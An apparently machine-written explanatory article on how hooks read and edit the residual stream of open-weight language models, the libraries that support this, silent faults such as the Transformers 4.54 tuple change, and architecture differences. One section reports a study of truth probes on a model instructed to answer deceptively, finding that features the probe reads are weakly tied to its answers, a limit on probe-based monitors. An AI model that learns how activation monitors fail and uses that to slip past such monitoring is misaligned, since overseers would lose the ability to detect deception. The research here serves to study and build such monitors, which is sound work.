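# Reading and editing the internal activations of open-weight language models: which safety tools carry over between architectures

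## What is the residual stream, and what can a hook do with it?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers learned during training. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data or code. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are examples.

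Anyone who runs an open-weight model can inspect its activations, the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes between input and output. Unlike weights, activations change with every input. Researchers copy them to look for signs of deception, for example, and overwrite them to change a model's behaviour without retraining it. Much of this work is done on a part of the model called the residual stream, using a programming device called a hook.

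### From tokens to scores

Nearly all of these models are decoder-only transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which updates one vector per position in the text. "Decoder-only" means that each position's vector depends only on that position and earlier ones. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the computation step by step.

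The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token in an embedding matrix. This vector is the first state of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then adds to it twice. The attention sublayer moves information between positions: each of its heads takes a weighted mix of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, transforms it, and adds the result at the current position. The feed-forward sublayer handles each position separately, with two matrix multiplications and a non-linear function between them. In symbols, with x as the stream at one position:

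```
x_mid  = x     + attention(norm(x))
x_next = x_mid + feedforward(norm(x_mid))
```

(Attention also takes in the earlier positions, which the shorthand leaves out. Some newer designs carry several streams per token, and these two lines do not describe them.)

The "norm" step rescales the copy of the vector that goes into the sublayer, while the stream itself passes on unscaled. Many accounts omit this step for simplicity, including *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing a model's internal parts. But the step matters when editing the stream. Each sublayer receives the vector divided by its overall size, so adding a fixed vector changes the sublayer's input more when the stream vector is small than when it is large.

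After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one column for each vocabulary entry. The product is a list of scores, called logits, one per possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Why the stream is a good place to read and write

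*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did the most to establish this running sum as an object worth studying in its own right. The paper points out that the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. It describes the stream as a "communication channel" because the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer gets its input from it and adds its output back to it.

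A hook can read the residual stream by copying it at one layer, which captures everything the earlier layers have passed forward at that position. It can also edit the stream by adding a vector, which later layers process like any other layer's output. The addition tends to last because information stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. After the last layer, the stream is a sum that includes the output of every head and feed-forward layer. Ferrando and colleagues show that the output matrix acts on each term separately, so each one's contribution to a token's score can be measured if the final rescaling is treated as a constant.

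Researchers usually describe the stream's contents as directions, meaning vectors that stand for a concept or behaviour, and seldom as single coordinates. One reason is that rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so nothing in the architecture makes any single coordinate special. Real models depart from this somewhat. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of its interpretability research, summarises a 2023 finding that individual coordinates do have special significance, an effect tentatively attributed to the Adam training algorithm.

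The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more components write to it than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculated that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Directions for different concepts therefore overlap, and an edit aimed at one can disturb others.

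Their analysis covered toy models of at most two layers, without feed-forward sublayers, and ignored normalisation. The additive form holds at any size because it is part of the design, but experiments are needed to show how a large model uses the space.

### Hooks

A hook is a function that runs when a chosen part of the model computes its output. Hooks are built into PyTorch, a common software library for running neural networks. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* defines a forward hook as one that runs each time a module, such as a layer or sublayer, finishes its computation. The hook receives the module, its input and its output. If the hook returns a value, that value replaces the output; otherwise the model continues as before.

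That particular command attaches a hook to every module at once, and PyTorch intends it only for debugging and profiling. For a single module the command is `register_forward_hook`. In simplified code, one hook that reads and one that edits look like this:

```
saved = []

def read(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(copy(output))        # returns nothing: no change

def edit(module, inputs, output):
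    return output + alpha * v         # replaces the output

handle = model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(edit)
model(prompt)                         # runs with the edit in place
handle.remove()                       # back to normal
```

What a hook captures depends on where it is attached. A hook on a whole layer, as here, captures the residual stream after that layer, while a hook on the attention sublayer captures only what attention is about to add to the stream. The hook never changes the weights, so removing it restores the original model. Specialised libraries provide simpler commands for using hooks.

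### What an API leaves out

Most people reach the strongest commercial models through an API, a remote interface that accepts text and returns text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send queries and examine outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities or some activations. White-box access gives full access, including activations, gradients (how sensitive the output is to each internal number) and the ability to train the model further. Downloading an open-weight model gives white-box access by default.

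OpenAI's commercial API lets developers request data beyond the generated text, such as log-probabilities, the sources of a web search, or an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning tokens. They cannot request activations. *Class ResponseTextDoneEvent.Logprob*, an entry in the documentation for OpenAI's Java library, describes log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, out of a vocabulary that typically contains tens of thousands or more.

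Even so, Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out architectural details such as the width of the hidden vectors. Each list of output scores is a linear transformation of a much shorter vector, so an evaluator with enough lists can work out that vector's length. But knowing the width of the stream doesn't tell the evaluator what it contains, and nobody can attach a hook through an interface that returns only scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors with access to a system's internals can scrutinise it substantially more closely than those who can only query it.

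### The basic operations

Six operations recur throughout research on activations. Below, h is an activation copied from the stream at one layer and position.

The difference of means is the simplest way to find a direction. Researchers run the model on prompts that show some property and on prompts that show its opposite, and subtract one average activation from the other:

`v = mean(h on positive prompts) − mean(h on negative prompts)`

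A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from the activation h. For a yes-or-no property, it computes `p = sigmoid(w·h + b)`, where w and b are learned from labelled examples and the sigmoid maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe does not change the language model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits Alain and Bengio (2017) with an early and influential use of such probes to compare what is linearly readable at different layers.

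The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final step to an intermediate activation, `softmax(norm(h) W_U)`, and shows which next tokens the vector would favour if the model stopped there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, a stream 1,600 numbers wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, middle layers often had a fair guess, and later layers refined it. The post suggests this works because each layer only adds to the stream, so vectors tend to keep the same meaning from one layer to the next. This is not guaranteed, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found the lens unreliable on two other open-weight models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

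Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the residual stream vector h while the model runs: `h' = h + αv`. α sets the strength, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. Because of the normalisation step, some researchers scale α with the length of h.

Directional ablation removes whatever the activation contains along a direction. With r as a vector of length 1, `h' = h − (h·r)r`. Steering adds the same vector whatever the prompt. Ablation subtracts a different amount each time, exactly enough to leave zero along r. (Researchers also ablate whole components, by replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average, for example.)

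Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a clean prompt about the capital of France and a corrupted one about the capital of Italy. If inserting a component's activation from the Italy run into the France run destroys the answer "Paris", the component was necessary for that answer. The reverse insertion tests whether the component's France activation is sufficient to bring "Paris" back in the Italy run. Rai and colleagues recommend measuring the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", since this cancels out the effect of components that favour both equally.

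A model with a three-dimensional stream and a two-word vocabulary can show most of this. The score for "yes" is the third coordinate, the score for "no" is twice the second, and there is no normalisation. The stream starts at h = (1, 0, 2). Attention adds (0, 1, 0) and the feed-forward layer adds (−1, 0, 1), which gives (0, 1, 3). The direction of interest is the third axis, r = (0, 0, 1).

| State of the stream | Vector | "yes" score | "no" score | Probability of "yes" |
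|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| After attention | (1, 1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| After feed-forward | (0, 1, 3) | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Final state, steered with α = 2 | (0, 1, 5) | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| Final state, third axis ablated | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| Feed-forward output patched | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 27% |

The first three rows are an example of the logit lens. The final "yes" score of 3 is the sum of 2 from the embedding, 0 from attention and 1 from the feed-forward layer. In the last row, the feed-forward output comes from a different prompt, on which that layer wrote (0, 0, −1).

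The effect of an ablation also depends on when the hook applies it. Suppose the hook ablates the third axis at the start, turning (1, 0, 2) into (1, 0, 0), and the two sublayers then add the same vectors as before. (In a real model, the altered input would also change what they add.) The stream ends at (0, 1, 1) because the feed-forward layer writes along the third axis after the ablation. Researchers who want to remove a direction permanently therefore often ablate it at every layer.

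### Reading and intervening

Reading an activation with a probe or a logit lens shows that it contains information in a form the tool can extract. Intervening through steering, ablation or patching tests whether changing the activation changes what the model does. It is easy to mistake the first kind of evidence for the second. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate true from false statements by a model's activations. The classifier worked best on the early to middle layers, and the paper concludes that the model is determining the truth of a statement at that stage. The probe alone cannot support this conclusion, because truth could be readable there without the model's later computation using it.

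A probe can also succeed by memorising which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task that gives each word a random label. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels, its success is little evidence about the model. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* cites work in which a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones did.

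Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether the features aligned with Bürger's truth probe also affect the model's answers, using Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct under instructions to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared on both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

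The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. The result also comes from only one model and one task. But the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading several times as much as the shared ones did, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such a probe as a monitor. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from True to False and only 4 the other way, so the edit had pushed the model towards "False" regardless of the facts rather than making it honest.

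The gap between reading and intervening varies by model. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for directions that encode what category a thing belongs to, such as Tokyo being part of Japan. They first checked whether the directions identified the right category. Then they edited the stream, for instance by subtracting "part of France" and adding "part of Germany" at the word "Paris", and counted how often the new category became more probable than the old. For living organisms, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 14B had similar reading scores, 0.90 and 0.80, but their editing scores were 0.65 and 0.12.

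Despite the low editing score, Qwen3 14B may still use the information through a direction that the method missed. A successful edit also needs checking, because a large enough push in any direction may disrupt a model. Rai and colleagues warn that artificial activations can put a model in states it never encountered in training. The standard precaution is a specificity control, which repeats the edit with a random direction of the same size. When Sakata and colleagues did this on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.0014.

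## How do hooking tools work, and what breaks when code moves to another model?

The code example in the previous section attached a hook to `model.layers[20]`. That line often fails on real models because developers name the parts of their models differently. Most researchers load open-weight models through Transformers, a Python library from Hugging Face. In that library, GPT-2's layers are in `model.transformer.h` and LLaMA's are in `model.model.layers`, so code that attaches a hook to one raises an error on the other.

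An error like that takes a minute to fix. Other faults raise no error. The hook runs and returns numbers of a plausible size, but they belong to the wrong token or to only one of the prompts. Hooking libraries hide the differences in naming, and some also test for these silent faults.

### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. According to its readme, Nanda had found plenty of software for running and training models but very little for studying how they work internally. The library's core was HookedTransformer, a single transformer program written from scratch. To support another model, contributors added code for its unusual features to that program and converted its weights to the program's format.

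The program has HookPoints throughout, each with a fixed name. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, a HookPoint passes its input through unchanged unless a researcher attaches a function to it. `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` is the residual stream after layer 5 (counting from 0) in every supported model, so a researcher could repeat an experiment on another model by changing little more than the model's name.

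Researchers using TransformerLens studied a rewritten copy of each model, and its activations could differ from those of the Hugging Face version wherever the code did. Rewriting models by hand also limited the library's coverage, which was roughly two dozen model families at version 2.0. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026), the project's maintainer, calls adding new models the biggest pain point of those years.

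NNsight, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, introduced, runs the Hugging Face code itself. The researcher opens a block of code and, inside it, reads or overwrites any module's input or output as if the value already existed. NNsight carries out those lines when the model reaches the module. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate this on Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "The truth is the". Their edit sets three feed-forward neurons in layer 16 to 10 at the last token, and the model continues with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes six lines with a plain PyTorch hook and three with NNsight:

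```
with lm.trace(prompt):
    mlp.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    out = lm.output.save()
```

With one extra argument, the same block runs on a remote server that hosts models too large for the researcher's own machine. NNsight leaves the original code in place, so it keeps the model's exact behaviour and Hugging Face's names. Here `mlp` stands for `lm.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj`, a path that doesn't exist in GPT-2.

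Pyvene (2024) applies interventions that the user lists in a configuration. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) is a small library for systems that TransformerLens can't handle, such as image captioners and reinforcement-learning agents made of several networks, and it includes more than 25 ready-made methods. In Poupart's benchmark, TransformerLens used extra memory to convert each model to its own format, and this overhead scaled badly with model size. Most of these libraries use ordinary PyTorch hooks underneath.

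### How TransformerLens 3 changed course

In April 2026, TransformerLens stopped reimplementing models. Version 3 loads the Hugging Face model and wraps it in an object called TransformerBridge, which provides the familiar hook names. HookedTransformer still works but is deprecated.

A researcher loads a model with `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")`. This function looks up the architecture's name in the model's configuration file and selects the matching adapter, as TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes. An adapter is a short Python class that translates one architecture into TransformerLens terms. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification*, every adapter must define settings, a component mapping and weight conversions.

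The settings record facts such as the type of normalisation and how the model represents word order. The component mapping pairs each standard name with a Hugging Face name:

| Part of the model | Standard name | GPT-2 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `embed` | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` |
| Layers | `blocks` | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| Normalisation before attention | `ln1` | `ln_1` | `input_layernorm` |
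| Attention | `attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| Query, key and value matrices | `q`, `k`, `v` | `c_attn` (all in one) | `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` |
| Feed-forward output matrix | `mlp.out` | `c_proj` | `down_proj` |
| Final normalisation | `ln_final` | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |
| Output matrix | `unembed` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

(An attention head compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each position gets, and then mixes the values accordingly.)

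The weight conversions reshape stored matrices. Hugging Face stacks the query matrices of all heads into one large matrix, and the conversion splits it into one piece per head. Many newer models have fewer key and value heads than query heads, so the adapter also needs the number of key and value heads. If that number is missing, the code treats the two counts as equal. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* lists this error among the common pitfalls.

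Finally, the bridge places a `hook_in` and a `hook_out` on each mapped part. The old names still work as aliases, so `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` now points to `blocks.0.hook_in`. However, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives `attn.hook_out` two old names that refer to different vectors, `hook_resid_mid` and `hook_attn_out`. In the previous section's notation, `hook_resid_mid` is `x_mid`, the whole stream after attention, and `hook_attn_out` is `attention(norm(x))`, only what attention adds to the stream. A researcher can check which one the hook returns on a GPT-2-style model by adding the layer's input, the hooked value and the feed-forward output. If the sum equals the layer's output, the hook returns only attention's contribution.

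Version 3.0 launched with support for 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, and the readme now lists more than 50 architecture families. A "supported" model may not have been tested, because the term means only that an adapter exists. The library's `check_model_support` function reports separately whether a given model has been tested.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.main_benchmark module* describes the testing tool, `verify_models`. The tool first compares the bridge with the raw Hugging Face model, and with a HookedTransformer version if one exists. It then has the model write text and uses GPT-2 to score the text's legibility. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* notes that these scores cover only English. The tool doesn't cover Mamba models, which replace attention with a different mechanism and have their own tests.

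Contributors often test an adapter on a miniature version of the model it supports. The 2026 commit notes in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* describe a batch of new adapters, co-written with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The adapter for MiniMax-M2 passed its tests on a tiny version of the model with random weights. The contributors registered the full-size models, which have over 100 billion parameters, as unverified because they lacked the hardware to run them. Testing on a tiny model will reveal a misnamed layer, but the adapter guide recommends testing several sizes because some bugs appear only in larger models.

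The same notes show that some parts are still rewritten despite the wrapping. The bridge recomputes attention for some architectures to expose the values inside it. One such component, which handles the compressed attention in DeepSeek's models, read a setting for the position encoding but never applied it. For models that use the setting, the recomputed attention differed from the original by up to about 0.005. Contributors found the fault only when they added another model with the same design.

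### nnterp: renaming without rewriting

Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, took a lighter route to uniform names. The nnterp library sits on top of NNsight and renames modules as the model loads. For GPT-2 the rules include:

```
rename = {"transformer": "model", "h": "layers",
          "attn": "self_attn", "transformer.ln_f": "ln_final"}
```

After that, `model.layers_output[5]` accesses the stream after layer 5 in GPT-2, LLaMA or Gemma. The original names still work. For an architecture that nnterp doesn't recognise, the researcher supplies the names in a small configuration object. Dumas lists 26 model classes that work, though support for attention patterns is unfinished for four of them.

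Each time a model loads, nnterp checks that module outputs have the expected shapes, that each set of attention weights sums to 1, that an intervention changes the model's output, and that skipping a layer "preserves causality", a property the paper doesn't define. The package includes the full test suite so that researchers can run it on their own models.

### The tuple that became a tensor

Dumas's main example of a silent fault comes from version 4.54 of Transformers. In earlier versions, a Qwen or Llama layer returned a tuple, a Python container that can hold several objects. The first item was the residual stream, so researchers wrote `output[0]` to get it. Since 4.54, these layers return the stream itself as a tensor, an array of numbers.

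The expression `output[0]` is valid whether `output` is a tuple or a tensor. It picks the first item of a tuple, but for a tensor it picks the first entry along the first axis, which is the first prompt in the batch.

```
# 8 prompts of 12 tokens each; the stream is 4,096 numbers wide

# Before 4.54: output is a tuple, (stream, ...)
output[0].shape                       # (8, 12, 4096): all 8 prompts
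output[0].reshape(-1, 4096).mean(0)   # average of 96 activations
output[0][:] += alpha * v             # steers all 8 prompts

# From 4.54: output is the stream
output[0].shape                       # (12, 4096): first prompt only
output[0].reshape(-1, 4096).mean(0)   # average of 12 activations
output[0][:] += alpha * v             # steers the first prompt only
```

Both averages contain 4,096 numbers, so a difference of means computed this way looks normal even though it uses only one prompt per batch. The steering line changes only the first of the eight prompts. Even if the vector flipped the answer on every prompt it reached, the researcher would measure a success rate of 12.5% and might conclude that steering barely works on this model. A trial with a single prompt would not reveal the fault, because the first prompt is then the whole batch.

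Some code does fail visibly. The expression `output[0][:, -1]`, a common way to take the last token of each prompt, used to return eight vectors. It now returns 12 single numbers, one coordinate from each token of the first prompt, which will usually cause an error in a later step.

Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but doesn't name or count them. The change probably came from an item under "Refactors" in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, which moved the code that handles attention and hidden-state outputs out of the model files. Users had little warning, because none of the six breaking changes listed in the release notes mentions what a layer returns. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Release v5.6.0*, from April 2026, lists the removal of an internal position-encoding function as a breaking change, and code that calls the function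 stops with an error.

According to Dumas, nnterp's load-time checks caught the 4.54 change on the first day. Its accessors, such as `layers_output`, always read and write the tensor, whatever the layer returns. Researchers who write their own hooks can get the same protection in one line:

```
stream = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
```

A hook that replaces a module's output must return the same type of object it received. The type can differ between modules of the same model. In the November 2026 release of NNsight, for example, a GPT-2 layer returns a tensor, while the attention module inside it returns a tuple. Dumas notes in the *nnterp* readme that NNsight's function for caching many activations at once also returns raw tuples.

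### Attention patterns that only exist in slow mode

An attention pattern is the table of weights that a head gives to the current and earlier positions. A hook can copy this table only if the software stores it. The "eager" implementation computes attention step by step and stores the table. Faster implementations such as FlashAttention merge the steps and never hold the whole table in memory.

In nnterp, researchers who want attention patterns must request them when they load the model and accept the slower eager attention implementation. The library finds the pattern by the name of a variable in Hugging Face's code, so Dumas warns that a new release can break this hook by renaming the variable. TransformerLens also relies on eager attention. For instance, its adapter for the Apertus model family forces it, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures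 package*.

The choice of attention implementation also changes the numbers slightly. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* puts the usual gap between the bridge and the original model below 0.00005 with eager attention in 32-bit arithmetic, and below 0.0005 with PyTorch's faster built-in version. The larger gap could mask an error of the same size from a bug, so the guide recommends eager attention for all comparisons.

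### Weight folding

Folding changes what a hook returns while leaving the model's predictions alone. GPT-2's normalisation first standardises the stream vector, giving z. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ, adds a learned offset β, and passes the result to the next weight matrix W. The scale and offset can move into the weights without changing the answer:

`W(γ ⊙ z + β) = (W · diag(γ)) z + Wβ`

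Here ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and diag(γ) is the matrix with γ on its diagonal. A hook on the normalisation step returns γ ⊙ z + β in the raw model and z in the folded model. For example, if z is (1, −1), γ is (2, 0.5) and β is zero, the raw hook returns (2, −0.5) and the folded hook returns (1, −1).

HookedTransformer folded weights by default because folding simplifies some analyses. It also subtracted the mean from the matrices that write to the residual stream, which changes the vectors in the stream. It did the same to the output matrix, which shifts all logits at a position by the same amount and so leaves the probabilities unchanged.

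TransformerBridge does none of this unless the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. A researcher who updates only the loading call in an old script can therefore get different activations from the same model. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends the setting for logit-lens work and for measuring each component's contribution to a logit. Code for these analyses often assumes that γ is already folded into the output matrix, so it would omit γ when run on raw weights. The guide recommends against the setting for matching Hugging Face's logits. The option `no_processing=True` provides the old hook names with raw weights. Researchers should record the setting with any saved probe or steering vector, because a vector fitted to folded activations may not suit raw ones.

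Even in compatibility mode, the same hook name can refer to different places in different models. `hook_attn_in` normally returns the stream before normalisation, but in OLMo 2, which normalises after each sublayer, it returns the stream after attention. DeepSeek V2, V3 and R1 compress their keys and values together, so the bridge has no separate hooks for the inputs to queries, keys and values.

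### Reading the wrong token

A hook returns one vector per token, and the researcher picks a position. Tokenisation decides which word that position holds.

In an example from NNsight's documentation, GPT-2 splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into 10 tokens. "Eiffel" takes up three of them, so "Tower" is at position 4, counting from 0. TransformerBridge has a setting, on by default, that adds a start-of-text token before the prompt. This brings the total to 11 and puts "el", the end of "Eiffel", at position 4. The bridge adds the token even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* traces most off-by-one errors to this setting. The bridge's `generate()` function accepts the setting but ignores it, so positions in generated text may not match those in an earlier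 reading.

Chat templates also shift token positions. The software wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking, and the template varies between models, so code that reads "the last token" may read a marker instead of the end of the user's question. The debugging guide advises researchers to check each model's own tokenizer file and not to copy settings from a related model, because two models with the same architecture can tokenise differently.

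Spaces and capitals also change how a word is tokenized, so "hello", " hello" and "Hello" are three different tokens. To measure the probability of an answer, nnterp therefore adds the probabilities of the word's first token with and without a leading space. If that token is only part of the word, such as "Ly" for "Lyon", the total also includes other words that start with it.

### Checks to run on a new model

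Six quick checks catch most of these faults:

1. Print the type and shape of whatever the hook receives, using at least two prompts in the batch.
2. Print the tokens with their positions, after applying any chat template, and confirm that the chosen position holds the intended token.
3. Compare the hooked stream with Hugging Face's own record, which Transformers returns when the researcher sets `output_hidden_states=True`. Entry 0 is the embedding, so the stream after layer i is entry i + 1. Use 32-bit arithmetic, eager attention and unprocessed weights, and start with a single token. The first layer where the two disagree locates the fault.
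4. If a small gap remains, repeat the comparison in 64-bit arithmetic. Rounding error shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude, whereas the gap from a bug stays the same size. In 32-bit, TransformerLens treats a gap of 0.0001 or more as suspicious.
5. Have the hook return its input unchanged and confirm that the logits stay the same. Then make a very large edit and confirm that the logits change for every prompt.
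6. Remove all hooks and run the first prompt again. In TransformerLens, a hook added outside the temporary commands stays active until the researcher removes it, and it will affect every later run.

A hook in the wrong place can still pass several of these checks. The stream has the same shape before and after attention, and a large edit at either point will change the output. Comparing values with Hugging Face's record catches a hook on the wrong layer, but the record doesn't include points inside a layer. To check those, a researcher has to read the model's code or rebuild the layer's output from its parts, as in the `attn.hook_out` example. Dumas describes nnterp's tests as sanity checks that can miss subtle bugs.

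A missing weight can also go unnoticed. The bridge's `get_params()` function fills in zeros when an architecture lacks a weight that the code requires, so an analysis of that weight runs normally and finds nothing.

Agreement with Hugging Face shows only that the tool reproduces Hugging Face's version of the model. If that version differs from the one the developer trained, the tool and Hugging Face will both produce the same wrong numbers. Placing hooks correctly also doesn't make readings from two models comparable. For example, layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but a quarter of the way through an 80-layer one.

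## Which differences between GPT-2, LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma change what a reading means?

Vectors read from the same place in two models can need different interpretations, because the models differ in how they represent word order, normalise the residual stream and build their sublayers. The table compares one model from each of five widely studied families. Most of the design details for LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen appear in the model descriptions in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), an analysis of 23 models, and *TTQ* (2026), a paper on running models at lower numerical precision.

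| Model | Position encoding | Normalisation | Feed-forward | Shared key-value heads | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Learned vectors added to the embedding | LayerNorm before each sublayer | Plain (GELU) | No | 1,600 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rotary | RMSNorm before each sublayer | Gated (SwiGLU) | Yes | 4,096 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B | Rotary | RMSNorm before each sublayer | Gated (SwiGLU) | Yes | 4,096 | 32 |
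| Qwen2.5 7B | Rotary | RMSNorm before each sublayer | Gated (SwiGLU) | Yes | 3,584 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | RMSNorm before and after each sublayer | Gated (GeGLU) | Yes | 2,304 | 26 |

The family name alone doesn't settle these points. Llama 2, for example, shares key-value heads only in its 70B version.

### Position, gates and shared heads

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the residual stream contains position information from the start. If the positive prompts are longer than the negative ones, a difference of means at the last token will include the difference between two position vectors. The other four models use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys inside each attention head by an angle that depends on position. Rotary encoding adds nothing to the residual stream, although later layers can compute positions and add them.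 A hook may return queries and keys before or after the rotation, and only the rotated ones reproduce the attention pattern.

The feed-forward sublayers compute their neurons differently:

```
plain:  gelu(x W_in) W_out
gated:  (act(x W_gate) ⊙ (x W_up)) W_down
```

In GPT-2, a neuron's value after the GELU function is never much below zero, so researchers can read it as a measure of how strongly the neuron fires. In a gated sublayer, the value is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. When it is, the neuron writes the opposite of its usual output. A hook on the gate alone captures only one of the two factors.

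In models with shared key-value heads, patching one value vector changes the output of every query head that uses it, so a GPT-2 experiment that patched values head by head can't be reproduced exactly. Gemma 2 also alternates between global attention and local attention, which covers only nearby tokens. In a local layer, distant tokens get zero weight by design, so the zero isn't evidence about the text.

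A researcher can't copy a direction directly between models of different widths, because a vector of 4,096 numbers can't be added to a residual stream of 3,584. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width, but they were trained separately, so their coordinates have different meanings and moving a direction from one to the other still requires a fitted map.

### What LayerNorm discards

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and the other four use RMSNorm:

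```
LayerNorm(x) = (x − mean(x)) / std(x) ⊙ γ + β
RMSNorm(x)   = x / sqrt(mean(x²)) ⊙ γ
```

*Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows that subtracting the mean removes a vector's component along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). If a hook adds the same number c to every coordinate of GPT-2's stream, the mean rises by c and the standard deviation stays the same, so LayerNorm removes the change. Every later sublayer and the output step read the stream through LayerNorm, so the edit has no effect on the model. A probe on the raw stream could still detect it.

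Adding the same number to every coordinate of an activation changes the output of RMSNorm but not of LayerNorm. For example, with γ = 1 and β = 0, both normalisations turn (2, 0, −2) into (1.22, 0, −1.22). If we add 2 to each coordinate of the input, LayerNorm still returns the same vector, but RMSNorm returns (1.55, 0.77, 0).

This is why HookedTransformer could subtract the mean from the matrices that write to GPT-2's stream without changing its predictions, while the same step could change a LLaMA model's predictions. For the same reason, the all-ones component of a steering vector has no effect in GPT-2, so anyone steering that model should remove the component before measuring the vector's length.

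The difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm is small on natural text. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. In both the LayerNorm and the RMSNorm models, the residual stream vectors were on average nearly perpendicular to the all-ones vector. So although RMSNorm models can use the component along that vector, it is very small in practice. The difference matters mainly for artificial edits.

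### Why the same push has different effects

Both normalisations also discard the vector's length. Before applying the learned scale γ, they stretch or shrink every vector to the same length, the square root of the stream's width. The effect of a steering vector v therefore depends on how far it turns the stream vector h. If the two are perpendicular:

`angle = arctan(‖αv‖ / ‖h‖)`

An added vector of norm 4 turns a stream vector of norm 10 by about 22 degrees. It turns one of norm 400 by about 0.6 degrees, and a 22-degree turn would take an added vector of norm 160. (The sublayer receives a slightly different angle, because γ stretches some coordinates more than others.)

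The norm of the residual stream varies within a model as well as between models. Gupta and colleagues found that it grows with depth, to an extreme degree in GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, so an α that works at layer 10 may do almost nothing at layer 30 of the same model.

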